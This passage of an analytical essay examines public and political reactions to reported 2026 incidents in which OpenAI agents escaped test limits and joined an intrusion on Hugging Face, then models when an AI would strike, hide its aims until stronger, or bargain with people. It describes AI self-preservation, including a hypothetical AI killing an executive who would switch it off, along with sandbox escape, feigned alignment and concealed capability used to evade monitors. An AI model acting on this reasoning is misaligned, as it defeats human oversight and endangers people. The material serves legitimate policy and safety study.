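CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) described OpenAI's later report, in which the company concluded that alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. The behaviour that led to the intrusion had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. Press coverage focused on what the staff should have noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs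 that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the METR findings on the discussion forum LessWrong, also criticised the company, writing that their criticism was "levied entirely at OpenAI" because of the restrictive terms it had set for investigators. Another asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack after reasoning that the attack was malicious, so that people could honour the agent. These are only two comments on a specialist site, but the second reader was distinguishing between agents much as people distinguish between members of a movement.

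The wider public fears the people who control AI more than the systems themselves. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from 30 September, 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing it. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, but more worried about human misuse. They thought companies and government shared responsibility for safety.

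Experiments on blame give different results in different cases. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events from the news, such as an AI beauty-contest judge that picked mostly light-skinned winners. When the story included a violation, people rated the AI's part as more wrong, but not the parts of the organization, programmers or users. They thought the AI's actions were moderately intentional. Even then, fewer than half were sure anything immoral had happened.

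People also blamed a machine that harmed them directly. For *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had a robot wrongly tell 40 students that they had done too badly in a game to win a $20 prize. About two-thirds held the robot at least partly accountable. The students blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than a vending machine.

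People can blame a machine less when a person is also at fault. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about fatal accidents in which a driver and an automated system shared control of the car. When only one of them had made an error, people put more of the blame on that one. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the driver. The Hugging Face case resembles the second situation because OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards and overlooked warnings.

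This matters for Abrahms's argument because people unite against whomever they hold responsible. If they think a company was careless with its systems, they will probably demand rules for the company, as they might after an explosion at a chemical plant. They could still treat a later system as an enemy if it acted after its makers had lost control of it, or if nobody could identify its makers.

### What companies and governments did

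The companies' responses were the most clearly connected to the incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the break-in, because it had said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside organizations' tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

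OpenAI's first round of restraint lasted only weeks, and a new incident led to a stronger one. The company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six weeks after its first disclosure. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had responded with a much broader pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government sites. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved the October release of an updated Astra that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

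Rival companies partly united. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. The break-ins strengthened Amodei's case, but he was also worried about AI systems helping to build their successors, a concern that long predated July.

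Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the AI industry. According to Axios, this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In September, Josh Hawley responded directly to the attack by opening a Senate investigation into it.

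In late July members of both parties in Congress proposed a law on emergency shutdowns of AI systems. According to *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), an article on the Russian news site АПН, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to turn off or restrict a system after a "loss of control". The triggers would include at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage, or a model's attempts to hide the means of shutting it down. Nothing that happened in July would have met the threshold for deaths. Congress has not agreed on any AI safeguards, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reported that members were likely to be away until after the November elections.

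President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that the United States would fall behind China. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reported. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord under which independent auditors would help check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The accord has no stated penalty for companies that don't comply.

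The accord and the channel came only weeks after the break-ins became news, so the incidents probably had some influence. But company leaders had also been asking for coordination, and the two governments were negotiating about trade and other matters at the same summit, so the timing alone is not enough to tell how much the incidents contributed. The response also shows how rivalry between states can limit cooperation. The United States took a modest step with China, but China was also its reason for refusing to slow down.

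### American opinion before and after July

Several pollsters asked the same questions before the incidents and after them. Their results suggest that the break-ins did little to change what Americans thought of AI:

| Opinion, and who asked about it | Before July 2026 (per cent) | After July 2026 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac, adults) | 44 in April 2025; 55 in March 2026 | 53 in September |
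| AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62 in October |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49 in August 2025 | 57 in October |

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the 11-point rise in the first row, all of which came before the break-ins. The 2-point fall over the next six months is too small to count as a change. The question about humankind's future seems closest to what Abrahms has in mind, and the share who saw that danger hardly changed in fourteen months.

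*對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the October figures come from a survey of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. A sample of that size should detect a rise of about five points. Opinion did shift on military targeting, a use of AI by people, so the public's views on AI were not all fixed.

Reuters and Ipsos found one sign of a change after July. In September, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). The September survey had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about as large, a 3-point difference could easily arise by chance. Even a real rise could have several causes. By September, company leaders had also called for a slowdown,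 news that 69 per cent said they had followed, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger of human extinction.

Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, put the figure at 64 per cent in a survey of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two polls used different samples and probably different wording, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people had become calmer. Demand for regulation was also high before the incidents. In May, 77 per cent of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI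 regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

By the autumn, about eight in ten Americans told the AP and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Just under half thought it highly important to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

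This agreement was not a rally effect, because people were dissatisfied with the leaders whom a rally would usually strengthen. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. CNA reported that 57 per cent of voters thought his administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 per cent thought the same of Congress. Views also differed by party. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, although 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation.

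The muted reaction fits the experiment on cyberattacks by Shandler and colleagues, in which only attacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. It also fits many Americans' own experience of AI. In the ABC poll, published in October, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally, and 50 per cent said it was good for them. People's views of AI come partly from everyday use, so a break-in at a company that most of them have never used may not change those views.

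These polls have limitations. The earlier surveys took place months before the break-ins, so a rise in concern after July could have cancelled out a fall before it. Pollsters did not ask what the agents had wanted. Except for the figures on party and age, the results describe Americans as a whole, so we cannot tell from them whether the minority who followed the Hugging Face story closely changed their minds. Nearly all the polls were American, even though OpenAI and Hugging Face have users in many countries.

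### Whether one system's act counts against all AI

After a human attack, people have to decide whether to blame only the bombers, their organization, or a whole population. Experiments suggest that people extend blame further when an AI causes harm than when a person does.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly on AI in government services. Participants read that either an AI system or a person had made a mistake, such as a wrong decision about someone's benefits, and then estimated how likely another AI system or another person was to fail. They generalized more from one AI system to another than from one person to another. The researchers attributed this to participants' belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

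Those experiments were about errors, but *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested immoral acts. In the first experiment, 720 participants read about an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. Those who read that the assistant had behaved immorally thought worse of it and of the whole group of assistants it belonged to. The effect was about as large for humans as for chatbots. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. The damage to the group's reputation persisted for AI but disappeared for humans.

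Participants in these studies judged the other systems immediately after reading a single story. American opinion has been stable since July, which suggests that one harmful act lowers opinion of AI less among people who have heard many other things about it or already thought badly of it. The polls and experiments are also hard to compare because pollsters asked about AI as a whole, while experimenters asked mostly about the moral character or reliability of particular kinds of system.

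If people did treat AI systems as one group, they would be overlooking large differences in how those systems behave. Most of the agents OpenAI launched in July had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at least one refused to join it.

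## Would open hostility by an AI unite people and end bargaining?

An AI that openly tried to seize power could give people a stronger reason to unite than any armed group has. A group that bombs one country often has sympathizers in another, and rival governments may benefit from the damage. But an AI that took control of the world's armies and factories would leave almost everyone worse off, including people who agree about little else.

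A single killing might be enough to unite people against an AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, consider an AI that kills a company's chief executive for trying to switch it off. They expect a much broader coalition to retaliate. The law treats the AI as the company's property, so the government would take the company's side. The AI would then be fighting a whole society, even though its aim, to keep running, was as limited as a separatist's.

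An AI that became openly hostile to a society would also lose whatever that society might have given it, such as computing time for its own projects in return for useful work. Whether an AI would take that risk depends on how likely it is to win.

### When a strike pays

Suppose victory is worth G to the AI, a strike succeeds with probability p, and a failed strike leaves the AI with nothing. If it doesn't strike, it can get a bargain worth B. A strike is worth pG on average, so the AI does better by striking only if pG is greater than B.

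Suppose winning is worth G = 100 to the AI and the bargain is worth B = 40. If people are divided and the AI has an even chance of winning, a strike is worth 50, so the AI does better to attack. If people would unite and cut its chance to 0.25, a strike is worth only 25, so the AI does better to take the bargain. Resistance can make the bargain the better choice without making victory impossible, as long as it pushes the AI's chance of winning below B/G, which is 0.4 here.

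The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Chance of winning | Value of a strike | Value of the bargain | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are divided | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Strike |
| People unite | 0.25 | 25 | 40 | Bargain |
| People are divided, but the fighting destroys 40 per cent of the prize | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | Bargain |
| People unite, but the AI sees only an even chance that they will keep the bargain | 0.25 | 25 | 20 | Strike |
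| People unite, but the AI would almost certainly win anyway | 0.95 | 95 | 40 | Strike |

People could deliberately reduce the prize. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. They argue that this might hurt an AI badly but people only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

The prospect of people uniting against it does not deter an AI that doesn't expect them to keep their side of a bargain. If the AI expects to gain nothing from bargaining, even a 1 per cent chance of winning a conflict is better. Salib and Goldstein think that current law comes close to creating this situation, because a company may delete or retrain its AI at will and nobody has to honour an agreement with it.

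Rallying therefore makes a strike less attractive to the AI by lowering p, while hardening makes one more attractive by lowering B. If one AI's attack led people to refuse all dealings with every AI, the other systems would have less to lose by attacking too.

An AI that can win outright does not need concessions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are cooperating to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and buy more computers. He would not expect AIs that could defeat everyone to compromise.

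An AI able to win a war against people could still lose a lot by fighting it. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to bargain with people. It would have to be able to win without losing much, before its opponents could destroy what it wanted, and have no use for their labour. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he frees her time for legal work, and an AI could gain from human work in the same way. They concede that this fails if people use up something the AI is short of, such as energy.

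### Hiding instead of attacking

Fear of a united response may deter an AI from attacking openly without making it accept the bargain, because it can also hide its aims and wait. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the AI and the bargain is worth 40. Its chance of winning is 25 per cent today and will be 80 per cent in three years, and it has a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection until then. Striking now is worth 25, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100, or 48, so the AI does best to wait. If better monitoring cuts its chance of escaping detection to 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 32, and the AI does better to take the bargain. Fear of backlash therefore leads the AI to settle, rather than delay its attack, only when people are good at detecting a hidden AI or offer it a good enough bargain.

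Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to hide their intentions until they have a real chance of winning, much as people planning a revolution mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks. If the threat were obvious, people could attack the few places that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would behave well while their numbers grew. They might also recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers for them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a capable AI does better to appear less capable if its capability is unrelated to whether its aims match people's. People would then underestimate p, the figure they most need to know.

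Fear of backlash also favours large attacks over small ones. If killing one executive would bring the same war as trying to disable every government, an AI that decides to attack has reason to try to win completely. Salib and Goldstein build this into their model by treating every attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. United resistance might therefore deter the small attacks that would have revealed the AI's aims, and the AI would attack only when it expected to win.

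People have a similar reason to attack early. If they think an AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.25 to 0.8, they cannot expect it to remain satisfied with a bargain worth 40, so they may want to shut it down while they still can. Powell treats such preventive wars as commitment problems, along with attacks made because striking first brings an advantage. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both commitment problems and mistakes about strength are especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. He proposes measuring capabilities better and capping how much they improve, which would make a bargain struck today more likely to suit both sides next year.

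Companies already limit how long an AI can wait, because they replace their models often. A model that expects to be deleted within months can't benefit from waiting years for better odds, unless it thinks its successor will share its aims. If people have offered it no bargain, a strike that is very unlikely to succeed may still be its best choice.

### Would people heed a warning?

A failed attack of that kind might save lives later. Writers on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an early harmful event that alerts people to a danger while they can still respond to it. Some hope such an event would persuade people to support rules when arguments alone have not.

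*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives several reasons to doubt that open hostility by an AI would unite people. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not attack clumsily, so a visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and companies could then explain it away. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies might blame the terrorist and say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They might also say that the AI had been too stupid to notice it was being tricked, and that a more intelligent one would be safer. People could also get used to the danger if each escape attempt by an AI were only slightly more competent than the last and so no longer news.

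The first reports might also be confusing. Suppose an AI managing several electricity grids cuts off power to hospitals. One utility might blame a faulty update and another a foreign cyberattack, and by the time investigators found the real cause, many people would already have settled on an explanation.

The supplement compares this with Covid. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility that it did was not enough to make governments ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. This is fair evidence that a shock doesn't automatically lead to the obvious precaution. It is weaker evidence about an AI attack with a known cause, because uncertainty about the virus's origin gave everyone an excuse to do nothing.

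The supplement also gives a contrary example. After September 2001 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks, because officials who already wanted to overthrow it used the attacks as an opportunity. Politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban the development of much more powerful systems, if they had prepared. The response would then depend heavily on who had an explanation ready, as it did in Russia and Spain.

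A clumsy attack by one model on its makers would also be some evidence about what later, stronger models might do, because companies build successive models by similar methods. AI systems are very good at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, so even a dangerous one might overestimate its chances and fail in public.

After the break-ins of 2026, companies paused some of their work but American opinion hardly moved, which supports parts of both views. The break-ins are a weak test of how people would react to deaths, because nobody is known to have died in them.

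Even if people heeded a warning, they might still be willing to bargain with AI, because they might blame a terrorist or a careless company instead of the AI.

### What people could offer an AI

People might learn that an AI is hostile before it attacks. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against the people who run them, to reveal that their aims conflict with their makers' and to cooperate afterwards. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option.

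The payments could be small. If an AI has a 2 per cent chance of seizing a prize worth 100, its attempt is worth 2. A promised payment of 5 is worth more to it, 2.5, even if it thinks the company is only 50 per cent likely to pay. One reader of *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that AIs with limited wants would be especially cheap to satisfy. If 1 per cent of the prize satisfied an AI 90 per cent as well as all of it, the AI would do better to accept that 1 per cent unless its chance of winning was above 90 per cent. An AI that wanted as much as possible would value the same share at only 1 per cent of the whole.

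Credibility is harder to provide because companies test their models with invented situations, so an AI that receives an offer may suspect a trap to make it confess. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which need less trust than a promise about the distant future. Israel's exchange of prisoners with Hamas had the same advantage. Politicians may also be reluctant to make deals with an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what such a deal would look like, and that the idea remains far outside mainstream politics.

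Salib and Goldstein want a more lasting arrangement. In their model, people and AIs each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

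One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the contract because the stakes would be small. In a model of this trade, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought. An attack would also end the trade.

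The result depends on how much both sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones, and say that including this would generally only require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. If gains lose 10 per cent of their value each year, one exchange a day eventually adds up to about 10,400, and one a week to about 1,500. Trade would have to be frequent or valuable to keep the peace, and an AI that expected soon to have no use for human work would value future trade less.

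Expectations matter even when peaceful trade is worth more than an attack. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Let q be the chance, in people's eyes, that the AI will trade peacefully, and V what they would gain from long-term trade. They do better to trade if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

If V is 10,000, they should trade if q is above one in six. If V is 6,000, q has to be above one half. A hostile act would lower q, so it might end a modest trading relationship but leave a very valuable one intact.

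Salib and Goldstein think the law would help hold people to their contracts, partly because it is slow to change. But a legislature can change the law quickly after an attack. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. An AI that relied on its contracts would have to consider that another AI's attack might lead a legislature to cancel them.

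*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs much stronger protection by granting them inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers they need to exist. This would make the bargain more valuable to an AI, but it could also make a strike more likely to succeed, because people could no longer take the computers back. If the value of the bargain (B) rose from 40 to 50 while the strike's chance of success (p) rose from 0.25 to 0.55, a strike would be worth 55 and the AI would do better to attack. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would stay loyal to the contract partly because it would also protect them from one another. That seems a good reason for most AIs, but a poor one for an AI stronger than all the others, which would have less need of that protection.

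Other legal scholars argue that people could grant AIs rights and still keep an off-switch, because the law already balances one person's rights against another's and sets procedures for limiting them (*AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, 2026). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that people can temporarily take an AI offline without permanently harming it. An AI that expected a pause and a fair hearing would have more to lose by attacking than one that expected deletion. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, since all of these could raise p.

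### How far an AI resembles an armed group

People have better grounds for blaming every copy of an AI for one copy's attack than for blaming a whole population for a bomber's. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so an attack by one is strong evidence about how the other might act. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single actor partly because identical copies with the same goals could act together. An attack is weaker evidence about models from other companies. Even copies can behave differently when they have different tasks or information, and most of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the July attack.

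People might still blame well-behaved AIs for what a hostile one did, as the experiments on AI errors suggest. They would then lose possible helpers, because those AIs may be the best way to find dangerous ones. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* shows how this help could fail. In its model, aligned AIs leave some resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster unless monitors catch them.

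Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20 per cent of their resources, monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs when all the monitors are aligned, and a misaligned AI loses half its resources when caught. If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, misaligned AIs die out when they make up less than half of it and take over when they make up more. People who rejected all AI help after an attack would lose this protection while most AIs were still aligned, but AI monitors would no longer protect people once most had become misaligned.

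Dependence on AI could divide the targets of a hostile AI. Armed groups seldom supply anything important to the countries they attack, but AI systems would. Suppose that 100 countries would each lose 100 if an AI took over, and that the chance of a takeover would fall from 50% to 25% if they all switched off their AI systems. Each country would then gain 25 on average. If each would lose 5 by switching off, they should all do it. But if every country's systems add equally to the risk, one country acting alone would lower the chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, a gain of 0.25, so no country has reason to go first. A country that ran a fifth of the world's AI systems could lower the chance by 5 points and roughly break even. Agreement between the few countries with the most AI would therefore matter much more than agreement among all 100.

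The AI could also pay some people to stay on its side. In the mutualism model, an AI depends on some people more than others, and pays a supplier the full value of its cooperation only if nobody else can provide the same thing. The only maker of an essential chip could get a great deal from the AI, while a haulage company with many competitors would get very little. The people who could hurt the AI most by refusing to deal with it would then also have the most to lose by refusing. Cold Takes describes another inducement, a sincere promise that the AIs will treat their human helpers better once they are in charge. Some civilians in civil wars side with rebels for a similar reason.

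People can unite against an attacker only if they know who it is. An armed group that wants a concession usually has to tell the government what it wants. An AI that wanted one would also have to send a demand, though it could pose as a human group. An AI preparing to take power by brute force would have no demand to make, so it would do better to stay hidden, or to make its attacks look like the work of criminals or a foreign government. Two countries that ought to unite against it might then fight each other. Even the AI's owner may not know at first who is behind an attack, as OpenAI did not in July.

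An AI's promise might be easier to check than a human group's. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate fully even if they meet only once. The early methods were fragile because they required the code to match exactly. Later researchers let programs simulate each other, which can build trust but also make new kinds of threat possible. In experiments, language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived.

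People can copy a large model's weights but cannot yet reliably work out its aims from them. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that interpretability tools, which are used to study what happens inside a model, might one day let people verify an AI's commitments. For now people rely mostly on a model's behavior, and a model can behave well to pass a test. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, which decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations.

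A better way to check the AI's promise would lower *a*, the chance in the compliance condition that punishment follows even if the target complies. It would help even after an attack, when few people would trust the AI's word. But a company that later retrained the AI might have to check the promise again, because the new version could have different aims.

The AI has to trust people's promises too, and may have a harder time checking them. A company often controls everything its model sees, including any evidence that the company has kept its promises.
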